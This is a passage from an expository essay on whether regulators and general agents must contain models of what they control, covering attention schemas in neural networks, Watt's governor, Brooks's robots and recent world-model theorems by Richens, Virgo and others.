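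Their set-up made this easier than it sounds. The separate network found the spotlight from the square alone 61 per cent of the time, but its success rate was still 40 per cent when the square moved at random, because the square began on the spotlight and both moved down one row per step. The agent also had few other ways to carry information from one step to the next. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that they constrained the square heavily, and that a larger network or a memory might reduce the agent's need for the square.

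They also varied the noise, and the square helped most when about half the pixels were noisy. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight's position was obvious, and moving the square at random did little harm. Even then, the agent's square carried information about the spotlight. An agent may therefore acquire information about itself that contributes little to its performance, so finding a schema inside a trained agent does not show that the agent needs it.

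### Attention schemas in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use a different kind of attention. They compute scores that determine how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) apply Conant and Ashby's premise that "a good controller contains a model of the item being controlled" to this mechanism. They compared five arrangements in agents that had to cooperate, for example to avoid ghosts. In the arrangement that corresponds to Graziano's theory, an additional network learned to predict the output of attention and could switch off individual scores. This arrangement performed best, but Liu and colleagues describe its advantages as "marginal" and their results as preliminary.

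Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, adapted this design to sorting images, for example separating golf balls from garbage trucks. In training, they gave 95 per cent of the weight to sorting and 5 per cent to the network's predictions of its own attention. The schema made no significant difference to how well the networks sorted images. Farrell and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from a null result, but sorting images was the task on which better control of attention should have helped most directly.

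The schema did help when one network had to judge another's attention. A receiving network saw records of a sending network's attention and had to tell genuine records from scrambled ones. It was right 52.8 per cent of the time when neither network had a schema, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 54.6 per cent when only the receiver had one, 70.6 per cent when only the sender did and 80.9 per cent when both did. In a game where two networks coloured a picture together and lost points for overlapping, pairs with two schemas scored 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs with none.

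Farrell and colleagues suggest that learning to predict its own attention makes a network more regular, and so easier for others to predict. In the judging task, however, scrambling may have been easier to detect in the schema networks' records because those records had gaps. The gaps arose because these networks could switch attention scores off, which the networks without a schema could not do. The experiment does not separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of self-prediction.

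Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, report larger gains on a network's own tasks. Their module compresses a transformer's attention scores into a limited set of codes and then reconstructs the scores from the codes. The module raised accuracy from 78.7 to 96.7 per cent when the network had to switch between two questions about pictures of dots, but only from 83.44 to 83.46 per cent on photographs of diseased eyes. When images were altered in one particular way to mislead the network, the version with the module did worse than an ordinary transformer on one of the four image sets at every strength of attack. Several of the gains on language tasks were not statistically significant.

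The module models attention in a limited sense, since it summarises the current pattern of scores but does not predict how a command would change them. Saxena and colleagues compared transformers with and without the module, so compression or extra parameters could explain the gains as well as self-modelling could.

More recent work raises doubts about how much one can infer from behaviour. *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025), from UCSB's VIU vision lab, describes a simple image network that had no instructions about attention. Training on a basic task was enough to produce the behavioural signs of covert attention, which means attending to a place without looking at it. The lab did not test for a schema. But if a network can behave as though it directs attention without a separate part that does so, such behaviour is poor evidence of a controller of attention, and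 even poorer evidence that the controller contains a model.

### Predicting the inside of the body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth draws on the good regulator theorem to argue that a brain has to model the body it regulates. Interoception is the sensing of the body's interior, including heartbeat, temperature and hunger. In his account of interoceptive inference, the brain predicts these signals and uses the errors to correct its estimate of the body's state, much as the Kalman filter estimates the position of an unseen hand. The brain can also remove an error by acting on the body until the prediction comes true. Seth argues that emotions and the feeling of being a living body arise from these predictions.

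Prediction can help a controller act sooner. Suppose a runner weighs 70 kilograms and produces 500 watts more heat than at rest. Warming the body by one degree takes about 245 kilojoules, so if none of the extra heat escapes, the runner warms by half a degree in about four minutes. A controller that waits for a half-degree error therefore starts cooling the body about four minutes later than one that responds to the running itself.

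Yet the body can cool itself in time without a predictive model. A "prediction" of 37 degrees that never changes does the same job as a thermostat's set point. Sweating as soon as the legs start to run needs only a fixed rule, which is a mapping model. The brain needs a predictive model if it has to work out the effects of running in advance, for example to decide whether another ten minutes would be safe on a hot day. The good regulator theorem does not show that regulating temperature involves this calculation.

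Seth and his colleague Manos Tsakiris distinguish between *being* a model and *having* one. An animal's thick fur reflects the cold climate its ancestors lived in, so one might say that the animal *is* a model of that climate. An animal *has* a model if its internal states encode expectations, for example that the night will probably be cold. Conant and Ashby's title says only that a regulator must "be" a model, but interoceptive inference requires the brain to have one.

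A result by Baltieri and colleagues may help to close this gap. Virgo and colleagues read it as showing that being a model implies having one, in senses close to these. But Baltieri and colleagues assume that the controller can fully observe the plant, while in Seth's account the brain cannot observe the state of the body directly and has to infer it. Virgo and colleagues' own theorem drops this assumption. It shows that a system that regulates itself has a model of its environment, but that model may be trivial.

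Seth's defenders can give up the theorem and argue from physiology instead. Thirst fades within minutes of drinking, before most of the water has reached the blood, and someone who kept drinking until the blood changed would drink too much. Many of the body's responses are similarly slow, so the argument from delay applies to them as it does to hand movements. This is good evidence of anticipation, but in each case researchers still have to find out whether the brain uses a predictive model or a learned rule.

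### Free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the premise more general. His free energy principle starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a limited range of states, as a fish stays in water. Its sensory signals should therefore rarely be surprising, where the surprise of a signal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The average of surprise over time is entropy, which Conant and Ashby wanted a regulator to minimise. This shared criterion helps explain why their theorem appeals to Friston's school, and Virgo and colleagues see the theorem's influence in some of the school's recent work.

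An organism cannot usually calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a quantity that is never smaller:

F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x|s)]

Here s is the sensory signal, x stands for the hidden states that cause it, such as the state of the body, and q is the organism's current estimate of x. The first term is the surprise. The second term, which is never negative, measures how far q is from the best estimate available given s. Perception lowers the free energy F by improving q, and action lowers it by changing s.

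The probabilities p are the model. Free energy, F, has no value without them, so describing an organism as minimising free energy already describes it in terms of a model. The good regulator theorem does not independently support that description. The probabilities must also express what the organism needs, or a body that stayed at a constant but fatal temperature would count as well regulated. When a runner overheats to 40 degrees, p must still make 37 degrees the likely temperature. The probabilities are therefore partly a set of targets, which makes them a less straightforward model of the body.

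Friston and some of his followers reply that the whole organism is a model of its surroundings, so it does not need to contain one. This reply makes the premise easier to defend but less relevant to designing an AI system, because a system can be a model in this sense without storing any information about itself that it could use to plan.

### From one variable to a whole agent

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger writes about a model of the whole agent, and argues in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only self-models that their owners do not recognise as models. He and the neuroscientist Chris Frith have used the good regulator theorem in an argument about conscience. People try to avoid punishment by their group, which means regulating how the group behaves towards them. Frith and Metzinger argue that a person needs a model of what the group wants to do this well. Once a person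 has internalised this model, it acts like a second agent that regulates them in turn, which is why people feel guilty and even punish themselves when nobody is watching.

This is a plausible account of conscience, but the theorem contributes little to it. The person regulates the group, so any model the theorem requires is a model of the group. A person could also avoid most punishment with a few fixed habits, such as never jumping a queue, just as a regulator could keep a room comfortable by always sealing it. Frith and Metzinger need further psychological claims to explain why the model of the group becomes part of the person and starts to control their conduct.

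The attention schema also models only part of the agent. The second grid in Wilterson and Graziano's game shows where the spotlight is, but contains nothing about the paddle, the network that moves the spotlight or the training that produced that network. Even if the modelling premise were always true, it would require a model only of the thing being controlled, which here is the spotlight. It would require a model of the network only if another part of the agent had to control the network.

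The best reply is that an agent's parts affect one another. Running warms the body, heat makes it harder to concentrate, and a lapse of attention can cause a fall, so separate models of temperature, attention and movement would miss effects that matter. But separate controllers can often use feedback to correct the disturbances they cause one another. A shared model becomes valuable when the agent has to weigh these effects in advance, for example when a runner has to decide on a hot day whether to sprint for a train. Even then, the runner needs to know how heat and tiredness would affect the sprint, but not how the brain computes the decision.

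## Control without a model, and models attributed by an observer

A runner planning a sprint needs some way to predict its effects. Much of what animals and machines do involves no such planning, and since the 1980s some roboticists and philosophers have argued that competent control often needs no model at all. They point to mechanisms that do a job well with very simple internal workings. In these mechanisms, something other than a model must serve the model's purpose.

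### Robots without a map

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s repeatedly sensed their surroundings, updated a map, planned a route and then moved. This was slow, and the plan could fail if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) for leaving out the map. He built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and could work without the layers above it.

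His first such robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors. In the bottom layer, every echo counted as a push away from the object that caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If an object at one metre gives a push of 1, a chair half a metre to the left gives a push of 4 to the right and a wall one metre to the right gives a push of 1 to the left, so the robot moves right. The second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, which made the robot wander without bumping into things. The third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random direction.

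Allen stored no record of where the chair was. If someone moved the chair, the next echo changed, and so did the push. Brooks's slogan was to use the world as its own model. This works if the sensors can pick up whatever the next action depends on. The third layer also needed some information about the robot's own movement, because the robot had to keep track of how far its wheels had carried it.

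Brooks rejected explicit goals and the traditional AI scheme, in which a robot identifies and tracks every object, but he allowed "partial models of the world". He said this in reply to critics who thought he was banning all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review with the same main title as his paper, quotes the reply.

The approach worked well for getting robots to move around, but less well for longer tasks. Herbert, a robot from the same laboratory, was supposed to find drink cans in offices and bring them back. It was unreliable, and by 1998 there was no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. Higher layers interfered with the workings of lower ones, so a small change to one behaviour could force the builders to redesign the rest.

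The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor's wheel turn faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 10 and the right sensor 8. The right wheel then turns faster than the left, and the vehicle swings left until it faces the lamp. With uncrossed wires, it would turn away.

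The vehicle steers mainly by the placement of its sensors, since the difference between their two readings shows which way to turn. It has no information about the lamp's distance or its own size. The wiring does depend on one fact about the body, namely which wheel is on which side, much as an integrating controller depends on the sign of the plant's response. People who watch such a vehicle tend to call it aggressive or timid. Braitenberg argued that it is easier to invent such a machine than to work out its internal mechanism from its behaviour, and that observers usually overestimate its complexity.

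### Catching a ball and walking downhill

A fielder can catch a high ball without predicting where it will land, which would require knowing the ball's speed, direction and spin, as well as the wind. Suppose the ball is on its way down and the fielder runs so that the line of sight to it stays at 45 degrees. The ball's horizontal distance from the fielder then always equals its height above eye level. As the height falls from 10 metres to 1 metre, so does the distance, and it reaches zero as the ball arrives. This is the constant-bearing rule of the hunting flies, applied to height.

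The physicist Seville Chapman found in 1968 that a similar rule covers the whole flight. Let a ball stay in the air for a time T and travel horizontally at speed v. Without air resistance, its height at time t is g·t·(T − t)/2. Its distance from the landing place is v·(T − t). For someone standing at the landing place, the angle of sight θ therefore satisfies

tan θ = g·t/(2v)

so the tangent rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should back up. If the rise slows, the fielder should run in. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders in the 1990s and found that they ran so as to keep this rate nearly constant. They usually reached the right place as the ball did, rather than running there early and waiting, as someone who had calculated it could have done.

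The rule works because of geometry and an unbroken view of the ball. If the fielder loses the ball in the sun, the rule can't be applied, whereas a fielder with a predictive model could keep running towards the expected landing place. The rule also covers only where to run. The fielder still has to control their legs to produce the right speed, and the evidence for forward models in movement still applies to that control.

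Some machines can walk without a controller. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. The legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy lost each time a foot hits the ground.

McGeer used a rimless wheel, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke, to explain why the gait is steady. If the wheel has twelve spokes and all its weight is at the hub, each impact leaves it with cos² 30°, or three quarters, of its kinetic energy. If the slope adds 10 joules per step, the wheel settles at 40 joules just before each impact, since it then loses 10 and gains 10. After a shove raises this to 60 joules, the wheel loses 15 at the impact and regains 10, so it has 55 joules before the next impact and about 51 before the one after. A wheel that is slower than usual speeds up in the same way, provided it has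 enough energy to pass over the next spoke. The impacts therefore correct the wheel's speed without the feedback an engineer would otherwise use.

A defender of link 1, the claim that a competent controller contains a model, can fairly answer that the walker has no controller and so isn't a counterexample. But that means a designer can sometimes reduce the control a task needs by changing the body. The trade-off here is that the walker needs a suitable slope and cannot turn or stop.

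### The dispute over Watt's governor

James Watt's steam governor is harder to dismiss, because it is clearly a controller. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms hanging from it, each with a metal ball on its end. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. If it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made Watt's governor famous in cognitive science with *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995). He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and moves the valve. Watt's device has no such sequence, because the speed, the arm angle and the valve all affect one another continuously. Van Gelder denied that the arm angle represents the speed. He argued that calling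 something a representation should help explain how the system works, and that people usually explain the governor without mentioning representations.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argues that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the flywheel. On his account, a representation carries information about one thing for the benefit of another thing that uses it. The valve needs to open and close according to the flywheel's speed, but the linkage responds only to the angle of the arms. We therefore have to see that the angle stands in for the speed to understand why the device works. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist this description mainly because the governor's parts act on each other by force.

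The equations show a complication that both descriptions miss. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the conditions for steady running as

cos ψ = G/k and n²ω² = g/(l·cos ψ)

where ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, G the load on the engine, k a constant of the linkage, ω the speed of the flywheel, n the gear ratio and l the length of the arms. With arms 30 centimetres long, n = 1 and an angle of 45 degrees, the engine runs at about 65 revolutions a minute. If the load rises by 13 per cent, the arms settle at about 37 degrees and the speed at about 61. The governor therefore leaves an error, like other proportional controllers, so the internal model principle does not require it to contain a dynamic copy of the load. And since each steady angle goes with one load as well as one speed, an observer could equally say that the angle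 represents the load.

Bechtel seems right that the angle of the arms stands in for something, but it does so only in the way a gauge reading does. If someone disconnected the spindle, the arms would drop, whatever the engine was doing. Nobody could use them to predict what the engine would do next if the valve stayed open. Bechtel concedes that the governor is not a particularly interesting representational system.

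Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg then show how cheaply one can go further and give the governor a full probabilistic model. They write down a model in which the arm angle is a noisy sign of a hidden state, and the hidden state returns to a set value ψ₀. They treat the governor as an agent that acts to reduce the difference between the expected and the actual angle. After two assumptions, the equation for its "action" becomes

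da/dt = −sin ψ₀·(k/I)·(ψ − ψ₀)

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. This is the standard equation for the engine's change of speed when it runs close to its steady state. To get there, Baltieri and colleagues made the hidden state return to ψ₀ so fast that the expected angle is simply ψ₀. They also chose the assumed reliability of the measurement to equal k/I.

They conclude that looking for this model inside the governor is a category mistake. The noise terms express an observer's uncertainty and don't correspond to any part of the machine. They also remark that one could reverse the description and treat the engine as an agent that controls what it observes of the governor.

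### Regulation as consistent belief

If an observer can describe even a governor as predicting, perhaps every good regulator allows such a description. Virgo and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent and an environment modelled as two machines that change in steps. The agent's state x determines its action, r(x). This action and the environment's state y determine the environment's next state, y′, and a sensor value, s. The agent's state and s then determine its next state, u(x, s).

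A small thermostat fits this scheme. Its state is "on" or "off". The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The sensor then gives "cold" at 18 degrees or below, "warm" at 21 or above and "fine" in between. The thermostat switches on after "cold", switches off after "warm" and otherwise keeps its state.

The *good set*, G, contains the joint states of agent and environment that the observer counts as successful. For the thermostat, these are all the pairs with a temperature from 18 to 21 degrees. But the pair (on, 21) leads to 22 degrees on the next step, so a joint state can start in the good set and then leave it. A *regulating set*, R, is a non-empty part of the good set that the joint state never leaves after entering. Here it consists of six pairs that repeat in a cycle: (on, 18), (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20),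 (off, 19) and back to (on, 18). An agent counts as a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

The *belief map* assigns to each agent state the set of environment states that go with it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

(This ψ is unrelated to the angle of the governor's arms.) So ψ(on) is {18, 19, 20} and ψ(off) is {19, 20, 21}. An observer can interpret these sets as the thermostat's "beliefs" about the temperature.

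To count as beliefs, the sets ψ assigns must change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Suppose the heater is on, so the temperature is 18, 19 or 20. One step of heating makes it 19, 20 or 21. A sensor value of "fine" rules out 21, which leaves 19 and 20. The thermostat stays on, and ψ(on) contains both. It also contains 18, which the evidence had excluded, but the definition allows an agent to forget, though not to exclude a possibility without evidence.

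The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator with a given G and R if and only if its belief map meets three conditions. The beliefs update consistently, at least one agent state has a non-empty belief, and in every agent state the goal is met in all the environment states that the belief allows. The proof matches these conditions one by one with the definition of R. For example, "the joint state never leaves R" means that if y is compatible with x, the next y is compatible with the next x. In other words, the new belief never excludes an environment state that could follow from the old belief.

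Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one needs neither entropy nor full information, and it applies to every good regulator, as their title promised.

It achieves this partly because its requirements are weak. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the belief map is just the regulating set "in disguise". A single suitable starting point is enough to make something a good regulator. A pencil balanced perfectly on its tip in still air regulates its own uprightness by this definition, although it would fail if the observer included draughts in the environment. The observer has to choose the agent's boundary, its goal and the regulating set, and the attributed beliefs depend on these choices. Virgo and colleagues still regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system.

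### The doorstop and the detective

Their example of a trivial case is a doorstop. It has one state, one action and one sensor value, so it has only one belief, which is the whole of R. The belief amounts to "the door is in one of the states in which it stays open, and it will still be in one of them at the next step". This belief is consistent and meets the goal. The model behind it may be complicated, with hinges and gusts of wind, but the belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. The rule "always seal" that kept a room at 20 degrees is trivial in the same way.

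Virgo and colleagues' example of the other extreme is a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses. Suppose there are eight suspects, and each of three clues rules out half of those who remain. The attributed belief shrinks from eight names to one, and the detective's state has to change with each clue because the next question depends on who is left. Here the interpretation describes something the detective really knows. They place Braitenberg's vehicles and similar machines between these extremes, because such machines rely partly on their own states and partly on how their surroundings behave.

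So the theorem doesn't contradict Brooks, who could accept that an observer can attribute beliefs to Allen and still build Allen without a map. Conant and Ashby concluded that a designer may as well start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues say that this doesn't follow from their own theorem.

### A regulator of itself

The good set can also concern the agent alone. For example, a lizard might keep its body between 30 and 38 degrees by moving between sun and shade. If the lizard's body is part of the agent, the good set contains every pair in which the body temperature is in this range, whatever the weather. The theorem still applies, and the beliefs are still sets of environment states. For a body at 37 degrees, the belief might be that there is cool enough shade nearby. As an informal corollary, Virgo and colleagues state that a system that is a good regulator of itself must have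 a model of its environment.

That is close to the opposite of link 3, which infers a self-model from self-regulation. The lizard's temperature helps determine which belief the observer attributes to it, but the belief is not about that temperature. Adding the belief "I am in this state" to each agent state would be trivial, just as it was trivial to include the regulator's own events in Conant and Ashby's S.

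The corollary depends on where the observer draws the boundary. If the observer counts only the lizard's brain as the agent, the lizard's body is part of the environment, and the attributed beliefs can be about the body, though still not about the brain's own processing. The older theorem also depends on the boundary, as the worn heater example showed.

In a 2025 paper on the internal model principle, Baltieri and colleagues show that once a controller has removed the error, it models the full system, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself. Their result needs one fewer assumption than Wonham's version. By "model" they mean a map that discards detail while respecting the dynamics. Here the map takes the state of the full system and keeps only the controller's part, so all it gives about the controller is the controller's current state. Any real content concerns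 the environment and the plant.

Baltieri and colleagues then reverse this map to get beliefs. In the earlier example of the platform with alternating pushes, the controller ignores the red and green lights. Once the error is zero, an observer who knows only that the controller's state is +1 can infer that the push is +1 and that the light is either red or green. On the next step, the controller's state changes sign, and so does the belief about the push. Baltieri and colleagues prove that such changes in belief always count as a form of Bayesian updating, although the beliefs specify only what is possible, not how probable it is.

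This form is odd because the observations make no difference once the error is zero. The beliefs for different controller states also never overlap, whereas the thermostat's two beliefs both include 19 and 20 degrees. Baltieri and colleagues therefore regard the principle's notion of a model as a special and rather restrictive case of the Bayesian one.

### Which attributed models are worth the name

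If every good regulator has a model, saying that a particular one has a model adds nothing to saying that it regulates well. The word "model" is useful only if some regulators have more of a model than others. Virgo and colleagues write that there is much more to say about triviality and suggest that numerical measures might rank interpretations, but they do not propose a measure.

An obvious candidate measure is the amount of information that the agent's state carries about the environment. A stricter measure counts only the information that the latest sensor value does not already provide. Their theory contains no probabilities, so we have to add some. We assume that the possibilities within each example are equally likely: the steps in the thermostat's circle, the two pushes on the platform, and the eight suspects. The two measures are then as follows.

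| System | Bits about the environment | Bits beyond the latest sensor value |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 0 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 0.33 | 0 |
| Platform controller at zero error | 1 | 1 |
| Detective after three clues | 3 | 2 |

The thermostat's memory gives no information about the temperature, because after "fine" the room is equally likely to be at 19 or 20 degrees whether the heater is on or off. The platform's controller does better, because the push can be worked out from its state even though the error stays at zero. The stricter measure also excludes the governor, if we count the force from the spindle as its input and ignore the short time the arms take to settle.

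Information alone is not enough, since two accurate clocks in different towns also carry information about each other. The information has to affect what the system does. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) offers a practical test. It accepts that a governor can "be" a model for an observer, but argues that we are justified in saying a system *has* a model if that claim leads to new, testable predictions. If the platform's controller has a model of the pushes, it should keep cancelling them after somebody cuts the error signal, and it does. The governor, by contrast, fails as soon as somebody cuts its spindle.

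The platform's controller, like the robot arm's integral term, would still fail a test for a predictive model. To pass, a system would have to hold information about actions it does not take and use it when the task changes. Allen's bottom layer, the fielder's rule, the walker and the governor each do a single job, so their success without such information is consistent with the claim that general agents need a model.

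## How broad a competence forces a world model

A robot that does one job well may need no predictive model, but it is less clear whether a robot that can do almost any job could work without one. Richens and colleagues read Brooks as claiming that all intelligent behaviour could emerge without models. Several theorems since 2021 challenge that claim. They show that an agent that handles a wide enough range of tasks must carry information about its environment, but they differ in how wide the range must be and how well the agent must perform.

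### Storing information before the task is known

In 2021, the blogger Wentworth published a repaired version of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. In his version, the regulator receives observations and stores a summary of them. Later, a message selects one of many tasks, and the regulator has to act using only the message and the summary.

Suppose a building's regulator gets weather readings at noon, stores a note and discards the readings. Depending on the readings, the chance of frost overnight is 10, 40 or 80 per cent. If the only possible task is to start the heating early when the chance is above 60 per cent, the note needs just two values, one for 80 per cent and one for everything else. If the evening's task might instead be to empty the outdoor pipes when the chance is above 20 per cent, the note also has to distinguish 10 per cent from 40.

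The posterior is the probability of each state of the system, given the observations. Wentworth assumes that for any two different posteriors, at least one task calls for different actions. A regulator that does every task as well as possible must then store something different for each posterior. If it also stores as little as possible, it stores the same thing whenever the posterior is the same. For example, it stores the same thing for two different sets of readings that both put the chance of frost at 40 per cent. What it stores then corresponds one to one with the posterior.

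This version deals with several of the objections to the 1970 theorem. The regulator no longer has full information about the system, and success means valuable outcomes on average rather than low entropy. A constant rule such as "always seal" fails if any task requires a different action.

But what the summary must contain depends on the range of tasks. If no task depends on the difference between 10 and 40 per cent, the summary can leave it out. The theorem also applies only to the best possible performance, and it requires the summary to contain an estimate of the system's state. It does not show that the regulator stores how heating would affect the room, which a predictive model would contain.

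Richens and Everitt varied the environment instead of the task, and proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which specifies what influences what. Richens and colleagues later showed that adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than handling new goals does. Suppose damp air makes a window mist over within one time step. In an unchanged house, an agent can pursue any goal if it knows how probable each combination of air and window conditions is after each of its actions, even if it doesn't know whether the damp causes the mist or the reverse. But if somebody starts wiping the window, the agent needs to know the direction of the influence to predict that the air will stay damp.

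### Many goals in one environment

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns a predictive model and does not require the agent to be optimal. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. It also assumes that the agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

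The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a series of n simple goals that the agent must achieve in order. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a long repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent's policy determines a single action from its goal and everything that has happened so far. The agent has a failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. If the best possible robot would get the fault repaired or reported 60 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

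### Reading a probability off the first action

Suppose that a robot's push opens a sticking drawer with probability 0.7. A researcher wants to recover this number from the robot's policy alone, without watching the drawer or looking inside the robot. For some number k, the researcher gives the robot a choice:

- press a red button, then push the closed drawer ten times and have it open at most k times, or
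- press a green button, then push the closed drawer ten times and have it open more than k times.

The buttons don't affect the drawer, so a competent robot should press the one that goes with the more likely result. For k = 6, the drawer opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so a perfect robot presses green. For k = 7, the drawer opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so it presses red. The robot switches from green to red at the median number of openings, seven. The researcher subtracts a half from this and divides by the number of pushes to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

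If an imperfect robot pressed green at k = 7, it would succeed 38 per cent of the time instead of 62, a failure rate of 0.38. A robot with δ = 0.1 therefore has to switch at the same place as a perfect one. Over a thousand pushes, the chances near the switch are so close to even that the robot could switch slightly early or late.

Each push involves two simple goals, pushing the closed drawer and getting the required result, so ten pushes plus the button make a goal of depth 21. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the researcher can recover the whole table of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals up to depth n, but their proof uses only about n of these either-or goals for each transition.

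### How accurate the model has to be

Let p be the true probability of a transition and p̂ the estimate. The theorem states that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the error at depth 501 is still at most 0.1.

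The error bound is larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. For p = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and depth 501, the bound is about 0.002, twice the probability. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that behaves as if the event never happens.

Richens and colleagues point out that an observer can fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, so such a fit doesn't show whether the agent has learned anything. Their own procedure has to return the environment's actual probabilities, to within the stated error, so it leaves an observer much less freedom than there is in attributing beliefs to a doorstop, as Virgo and colleagues do.

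### Goals that end at the next step

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that none exists for myopic agents, whose goals all end at the next step. Such an agent can act optimally by using a table that lists, for each state and set of desired results, the action most likely to produce one of those results. Any such table is correct in an environment where all actions have the same effects, because every choice is equally good. The probabilities in that environment can take any values, so the table places no limit on any single one of them.

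If the actions do have different effects, the table still shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the same point to explain why the good regulator theorem has trouble with constant policies, which can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires the agent to coordinate several steps.

Neither theorem covers the fielder who runs to catch a ball. The run takes several seconds, so it is not myopic in this sense, but it serves a single fixed goal. The main theorem applies to an agent that chooses well as the goal varies, as the robot does when the researcher changes k. A long task therefore doesn't force a model unless the agent can also handle many variations of it.

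### Recovering a model that was already there

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, and those with more experience could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04. The theorem's bound on the largest error shrinks at the same rate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked well on average.

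This is only weak evidence that competent agents develop models, because the researchers built these agents to estimate the transition probabilities from experience and plan with the estimates. The experiment does show that the extraction procedure can recover a model from the agents' choices alone.

Giving the same agent deeper goals reduced the average error only up to a point. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, then stayed there. The remaining error is about what one would expect from the agents' limited experience. They had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

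### Chance, hidden states and simpler goals

Practical agents often randomise their actions or see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, the procedure works only if the failure rate is below one half, and even then with a larger error. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and green buttons can fail at most half the time whatever k is, but we can learn nothing about the drawer from its choices.

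The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button the agent can act at random and will eventually push the closed drawer ten times, without ever noticing. Only the choice of button matters, and to get it right the policy has to reflect the drawer's true probability. Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without any information about the environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

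Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that does not randomise. The researcher can ask the robot to choose between making the drawer open several times in a row and making it stick several times in a row. If p = 0.7, the drawer sticks on a single push with probability 0.3, opens three times in a row with probability 0.343, and opens four times in a row with probability 0.240. A perfect robot therefore prefers three openings to one sticking, but prefers one sticking to four openings. These two choices place p between 0.68 and 0.72. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that with these goals the error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n, faster than in the original bound.

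Nayebi relaxes the theorem in another way, by requiring a low failure rate only on average over a set of test goals. The recovered probabilities are then accurate on average. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better option wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent chooses the worse one a fraction w of the time, its failure rate on that bet is

δ = w·4m/(1 + 2m)

In the drawer example with k = 7, m is about 0.117, and a robot that always chose wrongly would have the failure rate of 0.38 calculated earlier. To keep its failure rate on this bet to 0.1, a robot can press the wrong button at most about a quarter of the time.

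When states are hidden, Nayebi uses bets about future observations, which avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's version. If two histories call for clearly different bets, an agent with a low average failure rate must usually remember them differently. This result resembles Wentworth's but does not require the agent to be optimal. It does not recover the environment's hidden workings, because different workings can produce the same observations. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish things that its goals never test.

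### Competence in some places and not others

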